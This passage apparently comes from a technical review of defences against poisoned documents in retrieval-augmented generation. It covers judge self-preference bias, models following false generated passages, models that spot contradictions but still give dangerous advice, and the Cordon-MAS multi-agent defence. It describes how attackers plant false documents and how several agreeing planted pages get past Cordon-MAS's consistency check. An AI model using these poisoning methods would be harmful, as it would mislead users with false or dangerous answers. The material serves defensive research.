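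Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared win rates instead. They combined verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 into a "gold" judgment that stood in for real quality. If δ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival, b the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability, their measure is

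DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

In practice, DBG is the share of comparisons that the judge awards to its own answers, minus the share that the gold judgment awards to them. In the invented example, a perfect judge would score 9 points if the gold judgment had the same 10% error rate, so the measure is less sensitive to noise but still affected by it.

Correcting for the gold judgment can reverse a finding of self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, but the gold judgment favoured the Qwen answers 54.5% of the time, so the Qwen model slightly underrated its own answers. Without the gold judgment, it would have seemed to favour them, because the Llama model preferred the Qwen answers 50.0% of the time.

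Small models were much more biased than large ones. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, DBG fell from 41.7 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 for the one with 14 billion. Training a model to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias. Two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.8 and 0.6, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version. Differences this small may reflect errors in the gold judgment, which matched human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs.

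### Results for newer judges

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer models, and tried to remove the quality gap before measuring the bias. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval tasks out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each judge saw every such pair twice, with the order swapped. Its bias is

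β = ρ − ρ_null,

where ρ is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. The baseline ρ_null comes from pairs written by two other models, with one answer designated as the target, and is the share in which the judge chose the target both times.

| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
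| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Size and ability didn't predict the result. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of 22.6 points, while DeepSeek-V3-0324, an earlier model of the same size, was nearly neutral.

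Yang and colleagues designed the baseline to subtract general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but as defined it can't. It counts each pair of outside answers twice, with each answer as the target once, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice after the answers swap positions. This corrects for judges that choose by position, but a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

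Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then taking a majority vote. This cut β by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

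Language models wrote all the answers in these comparisons, so the results can't show whether a judge prefers machine-written text to human writing. That preference would matter when a screen compares a generated passage with an encyclopedia entry.

### Recognition or familiarity

One explanation for self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries and, in a separate test, tried to identify the one it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. All three models showed the strongest self-preference when the alternative was written by a person, though no human raters checked whether the models' summaries were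 better.

Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles raised their accuracy at recognising their own text above 90%. Across training runs, a model's preference for its own text rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. In a more direct test, they labelled the summaries with their sources, sometimes falsely. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. The labels had no clear effect on the other set, or on Llama 2.

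Models were worse at recognizing their own summaries when shown only one summary at a time. In that setting, only GPT-4 had more than trivial accuracy, and it rarely identified any text as its own. Self-recognition would therefore probably matter less in a screen that reads documents one by one than in one that reads them beside an internal passage.

The rival explanation is that judges favour text that is easy to predict. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, perplexity is

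PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A model builds its own text mostly from tokens it considers likely, so that text has low perplexity for it.

Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each Chatbot Arena answer for six open models. Four of the six favoured the answer with lower perplexity more than people did, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. For most of the judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship. The researchers couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, their most biased judge, because they couldn't obtain perplexities from it.

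Recognition of the author and perplexity may each explain part of the preference. Perplexity can't easily explain the label experiment, because the summaries stayed the same when the labels changed. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that wording matters. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same engaging style, the DBG of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This result fits either explanation, because the rewriting would have made the author harder to recognise and also changed the perplexity.

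A screening model that favours text it recognises as its own would be biased towards its own output, whereas one that favours familiar text could be biased towards nearly all machine-written text. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of passages from Natural Questions. The average was 36.1 for the human-written originals, 24.7 for rewrites by GPT-3.5, and 19.4 for rewrites by Llama 2 70B. The machine-written passages were easier for GPT-2 to predict, even though it had written none of them.

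### Generated passages against retrieved ones

The closest test in retrieval is *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024). For questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the researchers paired the top-ranked Wikipedia passage with a passage of similar length that a language model wrote in response to the question. They kept only the questions where the two passages led the answering model to different answers, exactly one of which was correct. The model then answered with both passages in the prompt, in random order.

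When given both a Wikipedia passage and a generated passage, GPT-4 answered only 17.7% of the Natural Questions items correctly if the Wikipedia passage alone had the right answer. It had answered all of those items correctly when given just the Wikipedia passage. When only the generated passage was right, GPT-4 scored 91.3%. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models scored between 15% and 22% when only the Wikipedia passage was right.

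To measure the preference, the researchers defined

DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret),

where ρ_gen is the share of answers that match the generated passage and ρ_ret the share that match the retrieved one. A value of 1 means that the model always follows the generated passage, and −1 that it always follows the retrieved one. The table gives DiffGR for Natural Questions items on which the generated passage was false, so the ideal value is −1 throughout. It covers only questions on which the model's answer from memory differed from both passages.

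| Model answering | Passage by GPT-4 | Passage by GPT-3.5 | Passage by Llama 2 13B | Passage by Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Every value is positive, and even the lowest, 0.31, means that about 66% of the answers taken from either passage came from the false generated one. Three of the four models had their highest value with their own passages, and Llama 2 7B had its highest with passages by a larger Llama 2 model. The questions differ from cell to cell, so small differences between cells mean little.

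The researchers had removed the questions on which the generated passage matched the model's remembered answer, so agreement with memory can't explain these results. The models gave the remembered answer only about 1% to 3% of the time. The researchers found instead that generated passages repeated more of the question's wording than retrieved passages did, and that the bias grew with this difference. Generated passages also tended to be complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut Wikipedia articles into blocks of about 100 words.

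In one TriviaQA example, the question is what the Allies called the German defence line of the First World War that Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. According to the Wikipedia passage, the British called it the Hindenburg Line and the other Allies adopted the name. The passage then moves on to a second line, from the Second World War, and stops mid-sentence. The generated passage repeats the question, then answers "Westwall", a fortification that it dates to 1936–1940, after the First World War.

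To test the effect of completeness, the researchers had models write longer passages, then cut them to the length of the retrieved ones. On Natural Questions, this reduced the DiffGR of GPT-3.5 from 0.75 to 0.49, and that of Llama 2 13B from 0.61 to 0.26 when the cut fell at the end of a sentence. A substantial part of the apparent preference for machine-written text was therefore a preference for passages that reach a conclusion. The experiment had no human-written passages that were equally direct and complete, so it can't measure how much of the remaining preference depends on authorship.

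### The same passage in human and machine wording

Chen, Jin and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of authorship. They took 1,000 human-written passages each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rewrite them without changing the information. They then copied every passage, both original and rewritten, and replaced the correct answer in the copy with a false one.

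The two models rated each passage's suitability for answering the question from 1 to 5, and were told to give a 5 only to clear, accurate and comprehensive answers. For a screen that passes every document rated 4 or 5, the published rating counts give the following pass rates.

| Rating model and question set | True, human wording | True, its own wording | False, human wording | False, its own wording |
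|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 60% | 65% | 48% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5, MS-MARCO | 66% | 69% | 48% | 49% |
| Llama 2 70B, Natural Questions | 38% | 62% | 30% | 57% |
| Llama 2 70B, MS-MARCO | 55% | 67% | 46% | 57% |

GPT-3.5 responded mainly to whether the passage was true. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 70B responded more to wording than to truth, and would have passed 57% of the false passages it had written but only 38% of the true ones written by people. On MS-MARCO, wording and truth had similar effects. The researchers conclude that self-preference has no significant effect in retrieval, but the ratings by Llama 2 70B don't fit that conclusion.

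The rewritten passages may also have been preferred partly because they were more complete. The human passages from Natural Questions were all exactly 100 words long, presumably because someone had cut them to that length, and the rewriting may have finished sentences that were cut off. On MS-MARCO, the Llama versions were about 40% longer than the originals.

The bias also depended on the instructions. When Chen, Jin and colleagues asked the models to rate a passage's general quality without showing them the question, both models rated their own false passages above true human-written ones on both question sets. A prompt that asks whether a document looks reliable may therefore be more likely to produce this bias than one that asks about a specific claim.

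The bias mostly disappeared when the models read a true and a false passage together and answered the question. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 chose the true answer 70.3% of the time when a human had written the true passage and 70.9% when GPT-3.5 had written it. Llama 2 70B chose the true answer about 81% of the time in both cases.

That seems to contradict *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, but the two studies used different kinds of machine-written passages. Chen, Jin and colleagues used rewrites of human passages, which kept the original information and so didn't address the question much more directly than the originals. When they had models write passages from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 preferred those passages 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS-MARCO. Llama 2 70B showed no consistent preference, choosing them 38% and 57% of the time. The samples had only 100 passages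 each, but the results suggest that directness caused more of the bias than machine authorship did.

Self-preference also increased in some tests when both passages were false. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 70B chose its own false passage over a human-written false one 65% of the time, compared with 52% when the test also included pairs in which both passages were true. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 57% to 64% on Natural Questions but didn't change on MS-MARCO.

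### Two routes into a screening decision

First, the model may favor the internal passage because it wrote that passage itself. If it wrongly recalls that Velmere's tramway opened in 1911, for example, it could keep its own passage and discard the encyclopedia entry with the correct year.

Researchers have measured the first two steps in this chain. Models often remember wrong answers, and the four models in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* usually followed a false passage they had written themselves over a correct retrieved one. But those models were answering questions and had not been told to screen documents. It is an inference that a current model with a screening prompt would reject the correct document for the same reason.

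TrustRAG's final prompt may strengthen the preference because it labels the internal passage as the model's own knowledge. In the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, a label naming the model as the author reversed some choices between summaries. Nobody in these studies tested whether such a label has the same effect on a choice between two dates. An operator could test this by running TrustRAG with neutral labels, such as "text A" and "text B", and checking whether it leaves out fewer correct documents.

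In the second route, the attacker has a language model write the false page, and the screen rates it above a human-written source. The evidence for this is the ratings by Llama 2 70B and the tendency of answering models to follow false generated passages. The ratings measured suitability on a five-point scale, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a screen would accept or reject a document. Newer judges also differ so much in how they treat their own text that the Llama 2 results can't predict how a particular current model would behave.

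The bias could also do harm when nobody is attacking. If a screen passes smooth, direct prose more readily, it will reject more sound documents that people wrote awkwardly or that the retrieval system cut off in the middle. In the Velmere example, the council history mentions the opening only in passing, so it would be more likely to be rejected than the encyclopedia entry.

Chen, Jin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues, which found that neural retrievers are also biased towards machine-written text. A machine-written page could therefore be more likely than a human-written one both to be retrieved and to pass screening.

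### Why another model family removes only part of the bias

An operator might respond by using one company's model to write the answers and another's to screen the documents. The DiffGR results suggest this could help, but changing the reader never brought the value to zero. For passages by GPT-3.5, the value was 0.68 when GPT-3.5 read them, 0.40 with Llama 2 13B and 0.31 with Llama 2 7B. For passages by Llama 2 13B, it was 0.58 when the same model read them and fell to 0.34 with GPT-4, but rose to 0.63 with GPT-3.5.

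Llama 2 70B's ratings showed a similar pattern. On Natural Questions, it rated its own true passages 0.56 points higher than the human versions, and GPT-3.5's versions 0.44 points higher. Its preference for another company's text was therefore about four-fifths as large as its preference for its own.

Using a different model as the judge can avoid the part of the bias that comes from a judge recognising its own writing, but the new judge may still favour text for its low perplexity, directness or completeness, whoever wrote it. Models from different companies may also write alike because they learned from similar data. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations, the models' DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the standard instruction-tuned versions. They suggest that the shared data made the models' answers more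 alike. This would reduce a judge's preference for its own text over the other model's, but might not change its preference for either model's text over human writing.

The attacker can also choose which model writes the planted page, including one from the same family as the screening model. Changing the screening model wouldn't solve the internal-passage problem either if the new model writes its own internal passage. To keep a model from judging its own text, a different model would have to compare the passage with the documents, but *Blinded by Generated Contexts* suggests that this second model would still often favour the generated text.

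### An experiment to separate truth from authorship

To settle the question, researchers could give one screen four versions of each claim: true and false, each in human and machine wording. Let P be the share of documents the screen passes, with T or F for true or false and H or M for human or machine wording. The average effect of authorship is

A = ½ [ (P_TM − P_TH) + (P_FM − P_FH) ],

and the average effect of truth is

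V = ½ [ (P_TH − P_FH) + (P_TM − P_FM) ].

A good screen would have a large V and an A near zero. Based on the pass rates for Natural Questions, Llama 2 70B has an A of about 26 points and a V of about 6, while GPT-3.5 has an A of about 3 and a V of about 15.

A third quantity, (P_FM − P_FH) − (P_TM − P_TH), measures whether machine wording helps false documents more than true ones. If it is zero and A is positive, the screen favors machine-written text equally whether it is true or false, so it misses more machine-written poison and rejects more sound human documents. If the quantity is positive, machine wording makes falsehoods harder to detect. The quantity was close to zero in both models' ratings.

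The test by Chen, Jin and colleagues used this basic design, but a version for screening would need several changes. People would have to write the false human passages as coherent texts, because replacing only the answer can leave contradictions that reveal the passage is false. All four versions should be equally long, complete and direct. The model should receive a real screening prompt and accept or reject each document, both with and without an internal passage beside it.

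The machine-written passages should come from the screening model, a model in the same family and a model from another company. If only the screening model's own text had an advantage, that would support the explanation that the model recognizes its own writing. If text from all three had an advantage, and it disappeared among passages with equal perplexity, that would support familiarity as the explanation. Researchers would also need to record which questions the screening model can answer without documents, since a model that can already give the right date may reject a false one however it is worded.

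The test would need about 1,600 passages in each of two independent groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between pass rates near 50%. Comparing different versions of the same claim should reduce that number, because the claim's difficulty would then affect both sides of the comparison.

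## Why spotting a false document may not protect the answer

A model can correctly label a document as false and still give the user the false answer it contains. How often this happens depends partly on how the system uses the label.

A single model can read the documents, possibly judge them doubtful, and write the answer in one pass, as with the prompts that Lai and Huang tested. Alternatively, a screen can remove rejected documents before the answering model reads anything, as in the per-document filter that Jung and colleagues tested. TrustRAG falls between the two, since its last model call receives a combined account instead of the documents.

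Let d be the share of targeted questions on which the model recognises the planted document. Let f_u be how often the answer follows the document when the model hasn't recognised it, and f_r how often it does so when the model has. Then

ASR = (1 − d)·f_u + d·f_r.

Removing the document makes f_r zero if no other page repeats the claim. In the hundred-question Velmere example, d was 80% and f_u was 50%, so removing the recognised documents gave an ASR of 10%. If the model had only noted its doubts and still given the false date in 30% of the 80 cases it recognised, the ASR would have been 34%. If recognising the document had made no difference to the answer, the ASR would have been 50%.

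### Acknowledging a contradiction and advising anyway

In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the single-pass arrangement in longer conversations. They wrote six dialogues on health, technology, finance and the environment, each with four user questions. In one, the user first asks about the benefits of vitamin D, then whether high doses are safe without medical supervision. Next, the user points out that some sources call high doses safe while others warn of kidney damage, and asks which are right. Finally, the user asks what daily dose to take.

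At each turn, the retriever fetched five documents from a collection of 2,000, 30% of which contained misleading claims added by the researchers. Earlier documents stayed in the prompt, up to a limit of 12. The researchers measured acknowledgement by searching the third reply for keywords such as "however". A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, rated how dangerous each reply was from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 counted as dangerous.

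| Model | Acknowledged the contradiction | Same, without counting "however" | Dangerous final advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 21% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 22% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 11% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 4% | 18% |

The models that acknowledged contradictions most often also gave dangerous advice most often. Within each model, the final advice was dangerous about as often whether or not the reply acknowledged a contradiction, with a difference of less than 10 percentage points. Yu and colleagues call this the monitoring-control gap. Typically, the reply mentioned the conflicting evidence but still recommended the dangerous option.

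Acknowledging a contradiction is easier than spotting a false document, though, because the model doesn't have to work out which side is false. The user's third question already states that the sources disagree, so a model can acknowledge the conflict by repeating what the user wrote.

The danger ratings are also unreliable. Human annotators rated 15% of a sample of 194 replies as dangerous, compared with 41% for the 3B judge. Agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.12 for the 3B judge and 0.38 for a 14B judge. Agreement between the annotators was 0.66. The automated judges often rated safe discussions of risks as dangerous, so a model that discusses conflicting evidence at length could score high on both acknowledgement and danger. This might be enough to produce the pattern in the table. The order of the models by danger is also doubtful,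 because the 3B judge's ranking had a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking.

Human labels give better support to the finding within each model. In a set of 450 labelled pairs of replies, which also covered other questions, all four models gave dangerous advice at nearly the same rate with an acknowledgement as without one, differing by at most 2.2 percentage points. But the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. If a model contributed 100 pairs, half with an acknowledgement, the test would usually miss a real drop in dangerous advice from 15% to 8%.

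The experiment also had no run without planted documents, so it can't show how much of the dangerous advice came from them. The closest substitute is a test in which the system used the true labels to remove planted documents from the stored set. Dangerous advice fell from 67% to 56% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 39% to 28% for Llama-3-8B and from 18% to 14% for Mistral-7B. Much of what remained may be false alarms by the judge. Some could also come from the model's earlier replies. If the model told the user that high doses are safe, that statement stays in the conversation after its source is removed.

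Yu and colleagues also report that the gap is wider in larger models. Among Qwen2.5 models, the rate of dangerous final advice rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 94% at 32 billion. However, a different judge rated the largest model, and it overestimated danger even more than the judge used for the others. Human annotators found the same trend among replies that acknowledged a conflict, rating 33% dangerous for the smallest model and 91% for the largest, but the 91% could be based on as few as 11 replies.

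By contrast, the commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave dangerous final advice at most 0.5% of the time with the ordinary prompt. Both are old by 2026 standards, and the main experiments covered only small open models, so the size of the gap between spotting a false document and answering safely is unknown for current leading models.

### Telling a model to doubt

The researchers then added instructions to the prompts for the third and fourth turns. Each cell of the table shows the share of third replies that acknowledged the contradiction, followed by the share of final replies that the 3B judge rated dangerous.

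| Added instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% / 67% | 12% / 18% | 24% / 39% |
| Evaluate the evidence critically | 76% / 57% | 21% / 19% | 36% / 52% |
| Express uncertainty if the evidence conflicts | 87% / 35% | 70% / 17% | 92% / 47% |
| Prefer recently retrieved documents | 91% / 64% | 60% / 16% | 64% / 55% |
| Identify contradictions first | 99% / 50% | 97% / 57% | 88% / 47% |

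Every instruction made every model acknowledge conflicting evidence more often, but the effect on how dangerous the advice was varied. A likely reason is that most of the instructions ask the model to state something and don't say what it should advise if the evidence conflicts. A model told to identify contradictions first can do so in one sentence, then recommend what it would have recommended anyway.

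The instruction to express uncertainty does connect the conflict to the answer, because it tells the model not to answer definitively. It worked best for Qwen2.5-7B, where human annotators also found an improvement, with dangerous advice falling from 15% to 8% and no increase in unnecessary refusals. The automated judge found no benefit for Llama-3-8B. The instruction to prefer recent documents settles conflicts by date, which is unrelated to truth, and would favour an attacker whose page is the most recent. Mistral-7B's jump from 18% to 57% is probably a judging error, since human annotators found 6% before and 5% after.

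Yu and colleagues argue that the models represent the danger internally but don't use that information when choosing what to recommend. They trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations from the third turn, and it predicted whether the final advice would be dangerous with up to 64.5% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The model's attention to words marking a contradiction was also two to four times as high when its advice was dangerous as when it was safe. They acknowledge that these are correlations. The classifier also worked best on the earliest layer, where activations still mostly reflect the input words, so it may have learned only which of the six topics tended to produce dangerous advice.

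### A warning placed beside the text

A separate model that only checks documents might do better than one that has to check them and answer at the same time. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested this with false medical evidence in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They started with 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each with reports of the relevant clinical trials. They then created 809 altered cases by replacing the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance.

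Without an inspector, nine models mostly gave the answer the original trials supported, as if the substituted treatment were real. When a prompt asked for scepticism, each model's share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points compared with the unaltered evidence. In one case, an altered report stated that 7% of children treated with "hammer" for an ear infection were still in pain after 48 hours, compared with 25% of those given a placebo. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model, concluded that hammer relieved pain better.

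In the inspector test, Gemini 2.5 Flash first read the question and the trial reports, with instructions to use general knowledge to look for false, absurd or dangerous claims, answer yes or no, and describe any problem it found. The system then gave the answering model (Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B) the inspector's result and the complete trial reports, including any claims the inspector had flagged, with instructions to consider both.

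The warnings made the answering models mention implausible evidence more often in their reasoning and slightly increased the number of "uncertain" answers. But Mo and colleagues found that the models still tended to accept the evidence, even when the prompt pointed out violations of common sense. They saw the same with another method, in which the model first answered from its own knowledge and then received that answer together with the reports. They do not give the inspector's detection rate, so we cannot calculate f_r or tell how many of the accepted reports had a warning attached.

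The prompt may have made the warnings easy to ignore. It gave the answering model no instructions for what to do if the inspector found a problem. It also defined "uncertain" as the answer for imprecise or missing evidence, which doesn't cover a clear trial result about a hammer. Some models also seem to have treated the substituted word as a label for the real drug. Qwen2.5-7B identified the drug the trial had tested and wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)" in its reasoning. Following the evidence in that case is less alarming than if the model had accepted that hammers relieve pain, but a user who saw only the final answer couldn't tell which had happened.

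Reading a false document may itself weaken a model's resistance to its claims. A case study tracked the word "toaster" using a classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations to tell everyday objects from treatments. After "toaster" had appeared about six times in an altered trial report, the classifier consistently labeled it a treatment. Mentions in random sentences from medical trials didn't have this effect. The study covers one word in one model, but it suggests that a warning has to counteract a change that happens as the model reads.

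The tests without any trial reports indicate what might happen if a screen removed the false text. The models chose "uncertain" more often in these tests, so removal would probably have prevented many of the false conclusions, but not all of them, because the question still contained the false treatment. When GPT-5-mini answered one such question in its own words, it stated that patients improved as much with sarin, a nerve agent, as with support for managing their own illness. It described the results of a comparison, though it had received no studies.

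### Checking before answering

*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared checking documents while answering with checking them beforehand. It has the same two lead authors as *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, so the two papers aren't independent evidence for the monitoring-control gap. The researchers used DeepSeek-Chat for every step and asked 50 questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions and SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

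In the single-pass version, the model had to look for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and lean towards "I don't know" if the documents disagreed. In the two-stage version, a first call classified the whole set of documents as safe or dangerous. A second call then answered from the documents if they were classified as safe, or from the model's own knowledge if they were classified as dangerous.

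| Method | ASR, SciFact | ASR, Natural Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54% | 14% | 34% |
| Check and answer in one pass | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| Classify, then answer | 14% | 6% | 10% |

Judging the document in a separate step and then acting on that verdict worked better, though nearly all of the advantage came from SciFact. The comparison also doesn't isolate the order of the steps, because only the two-stage version included an instruction for the model to fall back on its own knowledge.

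Yu and colleagues report that the single-pass model endorsed the attacker's claim in 24% of its replies to poisoned questions. They cite this as proof that the model detects contradictions and endorses the false claim anyway. But they don't report how many of those replies had identified a contradiction, so in some of them the model may simply have missed it. They also report that the model replied "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have been counted in both.

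### Keeping the answering model away from the documents

The paper proposes a defence called Cordon-MAS. Its central rule is that the model writing the answer may not read any retrieved text, even text that a screen has approved. The system divides the work among four agents, which are separate calls to a language model with different prompts and access.

| Agent | What it may read | What it produces |
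|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The question and the raw documents | Short factual claims on "claim cards" |
| Auditor | Claim cards | A risk score for each claim |
| Gate | The question and the approved claims | A decision on whether they are enough to answer |
| Synthesiser | The question and the approved claims | The final answer |

The Extractor turns each relevant statement into an entity, a relation and an object, and records which document it came from. The hobbyist's page on Velmere would yield "Velmere tramway, opened in, 1921". The Extractor doesn't judge whether a claim is true. This step is meant to strip away persuasive language and instructions so that they can't influence the later agents.

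The Auditor gives each claim c a risk score,

R(c) = I(c) · (1 − S(c)),

where S is the share of claims about the same entity from other documents that agree with c, and I is how much the answer would change without c. Both range from 0 to 1. The Auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65, withholds it as uncertain if R is between 0.45 and 0.65, and otherwise approves it.

No other page on Velmere supports 1921, so S is 0 for that claim. If the claim's influence is 0.8, its risk is also 0.8 and the Auditor rejects it. For the encyclopedia's claim of 1904, three of the four other pages agree, so S is 0.75 and the risk can't exceed 0.25. The prompt instructs the Auditor not to use its own knowledge, so this check doesn't require the model's training data to include Velmere.

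The Gate then classifies the approved claims as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. If they are sufficient, the Synthesiser answers using only those claims and cites them. Otherwise, the system declines to answer.

Yu and colleagues argue informally that instructions alone can't provide this protection. A language model computes its internal state at each position from a weighted mixture of earlier positions. To judge whether a passage is suspicious, the model has to give it some weight, and no prompt can guarantee that the weight will later be zero. By this argument, planted text can affect the model's computation, but a small effect needn't change the answer. In the main test, an undefended model that read the planted text directly still avoided endorsing the false claim on about 92% of the Natural Questions items.

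### Results and cost

On 241 poisoned questions from five question sets, the attack success rate was 2.1% with Cordon-MAS and 27.5% without a defence. RobustRAG was the next best method, at 14.3%. Results were similar when GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-32B replaced DeepSeek-Chat.

Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of clean questions on average. The table shows how this affected the three question sets whose answers the researchers checked for correctness. The share of all questions answered correctly is the product of the two rows above it.

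| | SciFact | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean questions answered | 74% | 50% | 79% |
| Correct, among those answered | 86% | 78% | 81% |
| Correct, among all questions | 64% | 39% | 64% |
| Correct without a defence | 46% | 66% | 67% |
| ASR without a defence | 62.0% | 8.2% | 20.9% |
| ASR with Cordon-MAS | 2.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

On SciFact, Cordon-MAS improved both security and clean accuracy. On Natural Questions, it cut the attack success rate from about 8% to zero but reduced clean accuracy by 27 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much worse a false answer is than no answer. The system also needs three or four model calls per question, takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary RAG and costs 2.8 times as much.

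A larger test gave much weaker results on SciFact. With 98 questions from a new random sample, the ASR was 65.3% without a defence and 46.9% with the original Auditor. Adding a check of whether each claim was plausible given the model's own knowledge lowered the ASR to 26.5%. The researchers consider this figure more reliable than the original 2.0%, which was one success in 50 questions. They attribute the difference mainly to the new sample, in which the retriever returned more planted documents that agreed with each other.

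An attacker can defeat the original Auditor's main test by planting several documents that agree with each other. If an attacker controlled three of the five pages on Velmere, S would be 0.5 for each claim of 1921. The risk would then be at most 0.5, so the Auditor couldn't reject the claim, and would approve it unless its influence was above 0.9. In a test with five CorruptRAG documents per question, the original Auditor lowered the ASR on SciFact only from 62% to 60%. The plausibility check lowered it to 26%, but makes the defence depend on the model's memory again.

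### What isolation leaves to the Extractor and Auditor

Separating reading from answering removes an attacker's rhetoric, but a false claim such as "1921" is still false when it is copied onto a claim card, so the Auditor has to catch it. When the researchers removed the Auditor and kept the other agents, the average ASR rose from 6% to 41%, although the Synthesiser still never read a raw document. That is higher than the 27.5% for ordinary RAG in the main test, though the runs weren't identical. A plausible reason is that the Synthesiser isn't allowed to use its own knowledge, so it can't reject a false claim that reaches it.

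The 2.1% figure is also low partly because the Extractor produced no claims from most of the planted documents, so the Auditor never checked them. For each question set, the retriever returned an average of 151 planted documents. Only 42 of them yielded any claims, and the Auditor rejected the claims from about 36 of those. The rest either contained nothing relevant or contained claims that the Extractor missed. Yu and colleagues therefore describe the 2.1% as a lower bound. If every planted document yielded claims and the Auditor rejected the same proportion, about 3.6 times as many would get through.

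A better Extractor could therefore give the Auditor more false claims to catch, even as it helped with clean questions. An operator might still want one. Cordon-MAS answered only 40% of the clean questions in HotpotQA, because the Extractor handles each document separately and can't connect facts from two of them.

The Extractor is also a language model that reads text written by the attacker. An instruction planted in that text might affect what it writes on the cards. The researchers didn't test this in the three attacks they designed against Cordon-MAS. If the Extractor left out the four claims of 1904, the other agents couldn't discover the omission, because they aren't allowed to read the pages.

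## How far the reported detection figures can be trusted

Researchers test most defences on planted passages generated by a single attack's published code. A screen can do well on such a test by recognising quirks of the generated text, even if it cannot tell true claims from false ones. The tests also contain a far higher proportion of planted passages than an ordinary collection would, so false alarms make up a smaller share of the passages flagged than they would in practice.

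### The question inside the passage

The released code for PoisonedRAG puts the target question, word for word, at the start of each passage it plants. Legitimate documents rarely contain a user's whole question, so a filter can catch these passages by checking for the question.

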